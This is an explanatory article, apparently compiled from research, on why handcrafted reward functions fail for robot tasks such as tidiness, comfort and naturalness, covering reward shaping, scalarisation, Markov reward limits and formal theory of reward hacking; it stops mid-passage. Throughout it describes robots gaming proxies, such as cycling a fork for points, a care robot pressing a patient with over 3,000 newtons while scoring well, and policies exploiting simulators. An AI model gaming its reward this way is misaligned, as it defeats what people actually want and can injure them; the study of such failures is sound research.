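# Why handcrafted reward functions fail for robot tasks such as tidiness, comfort and naturalness

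## Reward functions and the three qualities they are asked to measure

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. After each action, a program called the reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase the total score over time. In a handcrafted reward function, an engineer chooses the terms (what to measure) and the weights (how much each measurement counts).

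Handcrafted rewards often work when a sensor can detect success, as when a robot has to press a button. They work less well when people also want the robot to leave a room tidy, keep those around it comfortable or move naturally. Most people can see at a glance whether a table looks tidy, but a handcrafted reward has to reduce that impression to a formula based on distances, angles and forces, and the robot learns to maximize the formula's output.

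### How a robot learns from reward

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the robot receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the example of a robot arm whose state holds the positions and velocities of its joints and whose actions are motor torques. The state should contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. A single camera image is often not enough, because it does not show how fast things are moving.

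The rule by which the robot chooses its next action from what it observes is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. A policy earns a return, which is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. Motion and sensor readings are noisy, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs, and the goal of training is the policy with the highest average return. Training uses only the reward, not the engineer's intentions, so a quality missing from the reward appears in the robot's behaviour only by chance.

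### A reward for setting a table

Most handcrafted rewards are weighted sums. In one of Lee's examples, a mobile robot approaching a docking station receives a penalty at each step. The penalty is a weighted sum of the squares of the robot's distance from the station, its velocity and its acceleration command.

A household task needs more terms. Suppose a robot sets the table for dinner, and the household judges it on how well it arranges the table, how carefully it handles things, how fast it works, and whether people nearby feel at ease. An engineer might turn these criteria into reward terms as follows.

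| What the household wants | What the engineer measures at each step | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A well-arranged table | D: total distance in metres between the items and the places the engineer marked for them | 0.01 per metre |
| Careful handling | C: contact force above 5 newtons | 0.002 per newton |
| Speed | A fixed charge until the table is set | 0.01 |
| People at ease | N: speed of the hand in metres per second while anyone is within a metre, otherwise 0 | 0.05 per metre per second |

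The reward is then

r = −(0.01·D + 0.002·C + 0.01 + 0.05·N)

The weights determine how much of one quantity can be traded for another, even though the quantities have no common unit. With one metre of distance still to cover, each step reduces the reward by 0.02. Putting a plate down 20 newtons too hard for one step reduces it by 0.04, as much as two steps do. A policy that maximises this reward will therefore bang the plate down whenever doing so saves three steps or more, a trade-off the engineer may never have intended.

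The comfort term has a less visible fault. It penalizes the robot's speed at each step near a guest, but this gives the robot no incentive to slow down, because a hand moving at half the speed takes twice as many steps to pass and the total penalty for a given path is the same. Since every extra step also adds a penalty under the other terms, the best policy is to hurry past. Squaring the speed, as Lee does in the docking example, would fix this mistake. Engineers find this kind of mistake by watching the trained robot, and much reward design proceeds by such trial and error.

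Published rewards are built the same way. *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), a collection of simulated robot tasks for space missions, adds positive terms for subgoals such as approaching a target and orienting the gripper, and subtracts penalties for high contact force, energy use and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The paper calls reward engineering "nuanced and often subjective". *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated reward-writing methods by researchers from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, reports that language models that write reward code also mostly produce weighted sums, and that later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients.

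### Sparse and dense rewards

The engineer could avoid all these exchange rates by giving the robot a reward of 1 when the table is set and 0 at every other step. This is a sparse reward, which marks only success or failure. It rarely rewards the wrong behaviour, but it is very hard to learn from. As Müller and Kudenko (2026) explain in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, every failed attempt earns the same total, so the robot has nothing to guide it until it first succeeds by chance. An arm that starts with random movements is very unlikely to lay four places that way. Even after a success, the algorithm still has to work out which of many actions led to it.

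A dense reward also scores progress, as the distance term D does. Lee recommends such terms for early training but warns that each one creates an incentive, and that a wrong sign, a badly scaled weight or a forgotten failure condition can produce high returns without success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the resulting choice between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with the designer's intent and rewards that are well aligned but hard to optimise.

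### The reward and the standard behind it

If the reward may contain terms that serve only to help learning, it is distinct from the designer's standard. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) made this distinction precise. They trained a simulated learner on a reward function and scored its whole life with a separate fitness function. They define the best reward function as the one that leads the learner to the highest average fitness across the environments it may face.

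In one experiment the learner moved around a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the learner was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty learner could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of them beat the best reward based on hunger alone, and all of those also penalised thirst. Performance peaked within a narrow range of penalty sizes, and some rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the learner did not eat often enough.

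So a reward function can be the right one to train on even if it rewards something nobody values for its own sake. Designers can test it by scoring the resulting behaviour against their own standard. Singh and colleagues could run that test thousands of times because their standard was itself a formula. There is no such formula for a pleasantly set table. The standard is what the household thinks when they sit down to eat, and an engineer can learn this only by asking people.

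### Guidance that leaves the goal alone

Reward shaping means adding terms that guide learning without being part of the goal, but careless shaping changes the goal. Suppose the engineer gives the table-setting robot one point for every centimetre a fork moves closer to its place, and subtracts nothing when the fork moves away. The robot can then carry the fork ten centimetres forward and ten centimetres back, collect ten points, and repeat this indefinitely.

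Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the condition under which this cannot happen. The engineer picks any function Φ (phi) that assigns a number to each state, called its potential; a natural choice is minus the distance from the fork to its place. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the added reward is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

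Without discounting, the fork now earns ten points on the way forward and loses ten on the way back. The same cancellation works over a whole episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added. Over T steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state and s_T the final one. If the engineer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term is the same for every policy, so shaping does not change how policies rank. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) makes the same point about single decisions, noting that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

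Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. Any other kind of addition, except one that rescales the whole reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless the engineer knows more about the task.

The guarantee holds even for a bad potential. Müller and Kudenko rely on this when they fit Φ to the judgements of a small vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and judges which of two camera images is closer to the goal. Wrong judgements reduce the gain in learning speed but do not change which policy is best. The protection is weaker in practice because the theorem concerns only the optimum. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), a study of training a humanoid robot to run, notes that choices about networks and exploration keep real training runs from reaching that optimum in reasonable time.

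Potential-based shaping thus keeps added guidance from distorting the goal, but it does not correct a goal that was wrongly described in the first place. If the underlying reward makes it optimal for a robot to hurry past a seated guest, hurrying remains optimal after shaping. For tidiness, comfort and naturalness, most of the difficulty is in describing the goal.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

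The true objective is what the designer or user wants from the robot, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for it. All four terms in the table-setting reward are proxies. For example, distance from marked places stands in for good arrangement, and contact force stands in for care. Reward hacking is behaviour that improves the proxy score while doing worse on the true objective or failing to achieve it.

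This problem is an example of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Among tables that people have set, those with every fork near its usual place also tend to look good, so a fork's distance from that place seems a fair measure of how well a table is set. But training searches a far larger range of behaviour for whatever scores highest, including things no person would do, and in that range a high score may not mean a good result. For example, a robot could score well by putting each fork in its place even if it left a dirty plate beside it.

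### What tidiness, comfort and naturalness have in common

People judge tidiness, comfort and naturalness quickly, usually without being able to list their reasons. Each quality involves several criteria. Tidiness can depend on alignment, grouping and whether the things someone will need next are within reach. Comfort can depend on how close a robot comes, how fast it approaches, how hard it presses and whether its next movement is predictable. Naturalness depends on posture, timing and whether the movement matches what an onlooker expects of a body of that shape.

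Whether a robot's work counts as tidy or comfortable depends on the situation and the person. A row of identical place settings is right for a formal dinner but wrong for a table where one guest is a toddler. Someone who works beside robot arms every day may ignore one that makes a visitor lean away. The engineer's marked places and one-metre radius are guesses about what suits an average household on a typical evening.

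The three qualities also concern how a robot does a task as well as whether it does it. Sutton and Barto write that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game. In the same chapter, they suggest giving a pick-and-place robot +1 for each object and subtracting a little for jerky motion. This is consistent with their advice, which is about strategies, because smoothness can be part of what the user wants. The reward then has to include manner, which is harder to measure than whether an object was placed.

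*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that two of its authors rated clips of simulated robots for completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way the rater expected). Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. The lower correlation for naturalness is what one would expect, but ratings by two people from one research team cannot establish how people in general judge movement. The raters largely agreed on a benchmark with simulated humanoid bodies, where 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were zero, all given with high confidence. They were much less sure about robot arms, whose movements were less plainly wrong. It seems easier to recognise a grossly unnatural movement than to grade a passable one.

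In the same study, a simulated care robot scored well on the benchmark's own handcrafted reward for scratching a patient's itch, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Where handcrafted rewards do well

On Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks such as pressing a button or opening a drawer, the raters' completion scores correlated strongly with the benchmark scores (0.78). The correlation was weaker on the care tasks (0.36) and the humanoid tasks (0.26). A button press is easy to measure, and a viewer's judgment of it will rarely differ from a sensor's reading. Success in the care and humanoid tasks depends partly on quantities that are hard to judge from a video, such as contact force, so the weak correlations there reflect the limits of judging from video as well as the limits of the formulas.

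When success is that clear, the weights may not need to be very precise. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tested reward functions for simulated human arms on two tasks, reacting to a choice of signals and tracking a moving target. When the reward had no term for effort, varying the weight on distance across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. In the tracking task, any bonus for success between 0.125 and 1 gave good performance and plausible movement. Effort concerns how the arm moves, and its weight did need care. When it was too large, the arm failed the task, and the range that worked depended on which formula for effort the researchers chose.

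## What a single weighted sum can and cannot express

Adjusting the weights of a reward helps only if some set of weights leads to the behaviour people want. For some goals no such set exists, and an example with three behaviours shows why.

### Three ways to tidy around a guest

Suppose a robot tidies a living room while a guest is sitting in it. The robot can behave in three ways, and the household scores each evening from 0 to 10 for tidiness and for the guest's comfort.

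| Behaviour | Tidiness | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| A: clears everything, reaching over and around the guest | 10 | 0 |
| B: stays in its corner all evening | 0 | 10 |
| C: clears some of the room and passes the guest now and then | 4 | 4 |

One behaviour Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of behaviours that nothing dominates. A, B and C are all on it, since A is tidier than C but less comfortable, and B is more comfortable than C but less tidy. To choose among them, the designer needs a rule that turns several scores into one number. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) calls this rule a scalarisation function. When the rule is a weighted sum, it is called linear scalarisation.

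Give tidiness a weight of w and comfort a weight of 1 − w. The totals are then

A: 10w  B: 10(1 − w)  C: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so either A or B scores at least 5. C scores 4 whatever the weights, so it never wins. A household that would happily accept C cannot get it by tuning the weights. Raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the robot from sitting in its corner to climbing over the guest.

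If C had scored (6, 6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it. No w selects (4, 4) because it lies below the straight line joining A and B, in a dent in the front called a non-convex region. Such dents can arise in ordinary problems. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with some of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it keeps two sets of clients happy, but if that site holds less ore overall, no pair of prices will give it the highest total value.

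Experiments with learning algorithms show the same limitation. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a comparison on small test problems, weighted sums (linear scalarisation) had trouble finding solutions in the concave parts of the Pareto front. An algorithm that keeps a set of undominated options found most of them. Weighted sums are appealing because they are simple, according to *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning with several objectives.

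### What a coin toss changes

A robot that tosses a coin every evening to choose between A and B averages 5 for tidiness and 5 for comfort, which beats C on both. If we judge by averages, C is no longer on the Pareto front.

This holds generally. When a policy may choose at random, mixing policies fills in any dents in the trade-off curve, and weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy. So an owner who cares only about long-run averages has no reason to want C. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits the result about weighted sums to earlier work and shows that it can fail for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

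But no single evening with the coin-tossing robot scores (5, 5). Each time, the robot either pesters the guest or leaves the room a mess, and averaging across evenings hides that loss. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a patient choosing a treatment that trades a cure against side effects. The patient cares about their own outcome and takes little comfort in a good average across all patients, much as a guest cares about the evening they attend.

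Weights also give poor control over the mixture. At w = 0.5, behaviour A, behaviour B and every random mixture of the two score exactly 5, so the reward does not determine which one training will produce. Qiu and colleagues likewise note that even with random policies, the weights may be a poor guide to the resulting behaviour.

### Scoring by the worse criterion

Suppose the household scores each evening by the lower of the two numbers. A and B then score 0 and C scores 4, so C wins. The coin-tossing robot also scores 0 every evening, so its average is 0. If the household instead averaged each number across evenings and then took the lower average, that robot would score 5 and beat C.

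This solves the original problem, but the designer now has to choose the right combining function. Consider a fourth behaviour, D, that scores (10, 3). Many households would gladly give up one point of comfort for six of tidiness, but the minimum ranks D below C. Real preferences probably lie somewhere between the minimum, which allows almost no trades, and a weighted sum, which allows every trade at a fixed rate. We can't tell where from the scores alone.

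Chebyshev scalarisation is among the other functions researchers have tried. It measures how far a behaviour falls short of an ideal point on each criterion, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and uses the largest result as the score. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, it also selects C. In the *GraphAllocBench* tests, a smoothed version performed best on badly dented fronts. However, the method requires the ideal point, which a learning robot does not know, so the researchers used a moving estimate. Chebyshev scalarisation also left considerable gaps in its coverage of the front in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*.

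Another problem with a non-linear rule is that its results do not add up over time. If the robot receives rewards of (0, 3) in one minute and (3, 0) in the next, the minimums for each minute add up to 0, but the minimum of the combined reward, (3, 3), is 3. Standard learning algorithms rely on rewards adding up. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that with a non-linear rule, the robot has to base its choices on the reward it has accumulated so far as well as on its current state. That makes sense, since a robot that has already disturbed a guest twice should behave differently from one that has not.

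### Exchange rates between unlike units

Weighted sums work best when the criteria have prices. In the mining example, each weight is the price of a kilo of a mineral, so the total is an amount of money. The weights may change daily, but nobody has to guess them.

Contact force and misplaced cutlery have no market price. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, quote an earlier remark that it is hard to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. An engineer can always invent a figure. Roijers and colleagues discuss a railway line that would spoil a beautiful view, a loss that a planner could estimate from the fall in local house prices. They object that this makes people weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which is often much harder than choosing among real alternatives. A host may not know how large a reduction in contact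 force would justify a minute's delay, but can still watch the robot lay the table twice and say which attempt was better.

Taking the minimum of the scores instead of a weighted sum still requires someone to put them on a common scale, because it treats a 4 for tidiness as equal to a 4 for comfort.

The right exchange rate between objectives also depends on circumstances. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the brain assigns more value to food when an animal is hungry and more to drink when it is thirsty, so the exchange rate between drives keeps shifting. In a household, a minute's delay matters little before the guests arrive but more once the soup is on the table. Setting a plate down loudly matters more when a baby is asleep next door.

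An engineer can make the weights depend on the situation if the robot's sensors can detect it. But the weights for each situation must be set in advance, and no one will think of every situation. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged goods and lost production.

### Rewards that ignore the past

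The failures so far are specific to weighted sums of two given scores. A different single-number reward can select C by giving 1 point for C and 0 for A and B. Most of the theory about what single-number rewards can express, whatever their formula, concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that policies produce. One such task requires a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, no matter which.

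The tidiness rule that napkins should match has the same structure. Suppose there are two places to lay, the robot can fold each napkin into a triangle or a rectangle, and its state records only which place it is working on. Let t₁ and r₁ be the rewards for a triangle and a rectangle at the first place, and t₂ and r₂ the rewards at the second. Both matching tables must receive a higher total reward than both mismatched ones, so t₁ + t₂ and r₁ + r₂ must each exceed t₁ + r₂ and r₁ + t₂. No choice of rewards can satisfy this, because the two matching totals add up to t₁ + t₂ + r₁ + r₂, the same as the two mismatched totals.

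Two separate rewards can express the rule that the napkins must match. One gives +1 for a triangle at the first place and −1 for a triangle at the second, and the other does the reverse. Without discounting, the napkins match if and only if neither total is below zero. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves a general result of this kind, that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some collection of Markov rewards.

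Abel and colleagues also checked how common such failures are by testing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. A set was less likely to have one when its policies were less alike. These are toy problems with random goals, so the percentages are weak evidence about household robots, but the failures are not confined to specially built examples.

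Comfort often depends on the past as well. A care robot guiding someone's arm into a sleeve might jolt it twice. The person barely minds the first jolt, which causes a discomfort of 1, but a second soon afterwards makes them tense up and causes a discomfort of 9. If the state describes only the positions and speeds of the two arms, identical jolts must carry the same penalty. With a penalty of 1, two jolts total 2 instead of 10, so the robot will accept both to save a little time. With a penalty of 5, the total for two jolts is right, but the penalty for a single harmless jolt is five times too large, and the robot becomes needlessly slow.

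### Worst cases, gambles and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked which kinds of goal have this problem. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly from best to worst. It is easy to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal by rewarding only the action it takes in each state. But training rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training finds.

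They first proved that if a single Markov reward ranks policies in the same order as a goal combining several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. Apart from degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot rank policies by their worst average score across the criteria, put one criterion strictly ahead of another, or maximise one criterion once another has reached a threshold. People might naturally give a robot a goal of the last kind, such as "Tidy as much as you can, as long as the guest stays reasonably comfortable."

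Their second result concerns risk. We may prefer a robot that reliably scores 5 to one that scores 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists model this caution with a curved utility function, in which each extra point is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can reproduce that curve across all possible histories, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more, as it nearly always is in practice.

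The third group, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what could happen, such as an instruction that a robot should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. A guest might want to be able to get up and leave at any moment, even if they stay all evening. In one known room, an engineer could list every position in which the robot blocks the way and penalise those, but the list goes out of date as soon as someone moves the sofa. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward exists for any such task in any one environment, but that, except in trivial cases, no single reward works in every environment.

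### Adding history to the state

The standard reply to these impossibility results is that the state recorded too little of the past. If the state includes a count of recent jolts, a Markov reward can subtract 1 for the first jolt and 9 for the second. If it includes a camera image of the napkin the robot has already folded, the reward can add a point for folding the next one to match. Many of the results no longer apply once the state records enough history. Skalse and Abate grant that their result on risk has exceptions in environments where only one path leads to each state, because the history can then be read from the state.

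The number of states grows with how much the robot has to remember. A counter with the values "none", "one" and "two or more" triples it, which is manageable. If the timing of jolts matters, and the state records whether one occurred at each of the last 20 steps, each position of the arm has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible records. A neural network can be trained without visiting them all, but it still has to learn which parts of the record matter. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning, and Roijers and colleagues warn that it can make a problem intractable.

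The engineer must also know which parts of the past to record. Someone may flinch because of a jolt last week, or because a different machine once hurt them, and neither event is in the robot's log. Skalse and Abate add that a reward built around the histories possible in one environment may produce different behaviour in another.

### Is one number enough in principle?

A long-running dispute underlies these results. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, went further and proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. According to the paper, a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

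Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted sums miss the concave parts of the Pareto front, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priorities. They also reject the idea that a single reward is the general case and several rewards a special one, because a method that handles any number of rewards can handle one, but not the reverse. Their point about concave regions is correct, but it applies only to weighted sums, not to other single-number rewards.

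*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when the hypothesis is true. The paper treats a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a possible history or a lottery over several histories. Under its reading of the hypothesis, a Markov reward exists for a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The examples in the right-hand column below apply the axioms to a household.

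| Axiom | Requirement | A household preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Being unable to compare a tidier room with a calmer guest |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Three people voting on pairs of plans and going round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, does not change which is better | A cap on the average number of jolts |
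| Continuity | Some odds of the best and worst prospects are exactly as good as the middle one | Refusing any risk of injury, however tiny, for a tidier room |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same earlier event to two prospects multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that event | A second jolt that hurts more than the first |

The failure of independence is the least obvious. Suppose a family allows at most one jolt per evening on average and, within that limit, wants the robot to finish as soon as possible. Plan X takes 10 minutes with two jolts, and plan Y takes 20 minutes with one. Only Y is allowed, so the family prefers Y. Now suppose the robot flips a coin each evening between one of these plans and plan Z, which takes 30 minutes and causes no jolts. Mixing X with Z averages 20 minutes and one jolt, while mixing Y with Z averages 25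 minutes and half a jolt. Both mixtures are allowed, so the family now prefers the one with X because it is faster. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same reversal.

Whether this settles the dispute depends on whether one accepts the axioms. Their defenders can argue that a family with a cap on jolts should instead decide how bad a jolt is, and that anyone who lets a robot into the house has already accepted some small risk of injury. Completeness is harder to defend. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference, and cite the philosophical question of whether virtues such as justice and mercy are comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals whose values are all comparable and measurable on a common scale.

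### A reward that exists and a reward an engineer can write

Even a household that satisfies the axioms may be no closer to a usable formula. The first four guarantee a utility function u, which assigns a number to every possible history. Bowling and colleagues then define the reward for a new step as the change in utility it brings:

reward = u(history including the step) − u(history before it)

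For a dinner, the reward for each step is the amount by which it raises or lowers the household's rating of the evening so far. Such a reward exists, but to write it down, an engineer would need to know how the household would rate every possible evening at every point. The robot would also need to remember everything that had happened. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory, but the engineer would still need all the ratings.

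Efficient algorithms for constructing rewards exist, but they also require knowledge that engineers lack. Abel and colleagues devised one that finds a Markov reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. It requires a complete model of the environment and either the set of acceptable policies or a ranking. An environment with ten states and five actions has nearly ten million deterministic policies, and a living room has far more states. Knowing the environment also matters because, as Abel and colleagues prove, a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits all of them.

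Vamplew and colleagues make the same distinction using the example of a squirrel. One might describe everything a squirrel does as maximising a reward for survival, but that description would not help anyone build a reward that makes a machine behave like a squirrel. They argue that it is usually easier to specify several rewards and leave the trade-off between them open. Some methods do this by training policies that accept different weights after training. The engineer then doesn't have to choose the weights before training, but each reward still has to measure the right thing.

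Silver and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness. A footnote suggests that cleanliness could be "judged by occasional human inspection". The single number then comes from a person looking at the kitchen, so no engineer has to write a formula for cleanliness. They also propose human feedback for other goals that people can recognise but not define.

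## Theory of proxies that diverge from the true objective

Suppose some reward function captures everything a household wants from its robot. The engineer does not know this true reward and writes a proxy that comes close to it. Theorists have asked when training on such a proxy can leave the household worse off, and how close the proxy must be to be safe.

### Two behaviours in the wrong order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Each policy π has an average return under the proxy, J_proxy(π), and another under the true reward, J_true(π). The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

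J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if some policy π scores higher on it than another policy π′ but has a lower true return. An engineer who replaces π′ with π sees the score rise while the robot does a worse job for the household. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher score never lowers the true return.

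One example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true rewards for cleaning them are 1, 1.5 and 3 respectively, but the engineer's reward function only counts the number of rooms cleaned.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy (number of rooms) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |
| Kitchen only | 1 | 3 |

The proxy gives the two small rooms a score of 2 and the kitchen a score of 1, although the kitchen is worth more. A robot with time for all three rooms would clean them all and get the highest possible score on both measures. The proxy's incorrect ranking matters if the battery lasts only long enough for one of the two options in the table.

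If the kitchen were worth 2 instead of 3, counting rooms would be safe, because any two rooms would be worth at least 2.5 and no single room would be worth more than 2. The engineer writes the same formula in both cases, so whether it is hackable depends on the kitchen's value, which nobody has written down.

Leaving a room out of the proxy can also be harmless or harmful. If all three rooms are worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse combination above a better one. But a proxy that rewards only the attic ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, even though those two are worth more. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that omissions are safe as long as everything omitted matters less, in total, than any single thing included. By that rule, an engineer could leave comfort out of a tidying reward only if all of a guest's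 discomfort mattered less than any single item the reward counts, such as one misplaced fork.

### Why random policies leave no safe proxy

The case with the kitchen worth 2 is safe only if the robot doesn't choose rooms at random. Suppose it always cleans the attic and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom too. On average, it cleans 1.5 rooms, for a true value of 1.75. Cleaning only the kitchen counts as 1 room but has a true value of 2, so the proxy again ranks the worse policy higher.

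Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward. They prove that, across all stochastic policies, which choose actions at random with fixed probabilities in each state, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

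A policy change can improve the proxy return while reducing the true return, for a geometric reason. Each policy can be represented as a point in space whose coordinates count how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's average return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so a reward function is like an even slope across the space. Suppose the proxy rises towards the north and the true reward towards the north-east. Moving two steps west and one step north then increases the proxy return and reduces the true return. Such a move exists whenever the two slopes point in different directions, however small the angle between them.

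The argument only requires that policies can be varied slightly in every direction, so it still applies if we exclude bad policies. Skalse and colleagues show that the result also holds among policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score, and among policies that are almost deterministic.

The result is weaker for a finite list of policies, because their visit counts are separate points with gaps between them. Some useful unhackable proxy then always exists, apart from one degenerate case. It can be found by gradually tilting the slope of the true reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap ranks. A proxy with this slope no longer distinguishes between those two policies, but it doesn't reverse the ranking of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the visit counts must not all lie on one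 line. Along a line, the reward can only rise, fall or stay level, so the first tie would make every policy tie.

The deterministic policies of a small environment form a finite list. This is little help to an engineer, who would need to know the true reward to find the right adjustment to the proxy. Training also tends to pass through random policies, which are not on that list, because the robot has to try different actions.

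Robots that learn in simulation face a second version of the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to simulators, where one policy does better than another in simulation but worse in reality. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and that the conditions guaranteeing a safe proxy on a finite set of policies do not guarantee a safe simulator. Even with a perfect reward, then, a robot could learn to stack cushions in a way that works only in simulation.

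### From a possible reversal to an actual failure

It is easy to read too much into these theorems, because a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if their true values differ only slightly or training would never produce either one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts behaviours with a low proxy score and a high true value, most of which are harmless because training is unlikely to find them. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest that later work could ignore reversals below some size, or weight each one by the chance that training will encounter it.

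Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true return. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, and gave each a random true reward. Their proxies ranged from near-copies of that reward to unrelated rewards. They optimised each proxy with increasing intensity and tracked the true return, which rose to a peak and then dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

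They explain the drop in true reward with the same geometry. Each policy corresponds to a point in a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and for any reward at least one corner is optimal. Light optimisation of the proxy moves the policy in a direction that usually improves both the proxy and the true reward. Heavier optimisation pushes it along the faces towards the proxy's best corner, which may be poor for the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is large enough.

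The 19.3% figure comes from tiny environments with rewards that nobody designed, so it does not estimate how often robots fail. It counts drops of any size but omits cases in which the true return levelled off at a poor value without falling, which a household would still call failures. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the drop and prove that it works. Stopping early forgoes any further improvement that training on the proxy would have brought.

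### What happens to comfort when the reward omits it

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study one kind of mistake, a reward that leaves something out. Their result is more specific about which quality will suffer than a proof that some reversal exists. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people always want more of each. All the attributes draw on limited resources, but the robot's reward includes only some of the attributes.

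For a tidying robot, the attributes might be tidiness and comfort, and the limited resource might be time. A robot that waits for a guest to move, or goes the long way round, has less time to pick things up. Suppose the two scores must satisfy

tidiness² + comfort² ≤ 100

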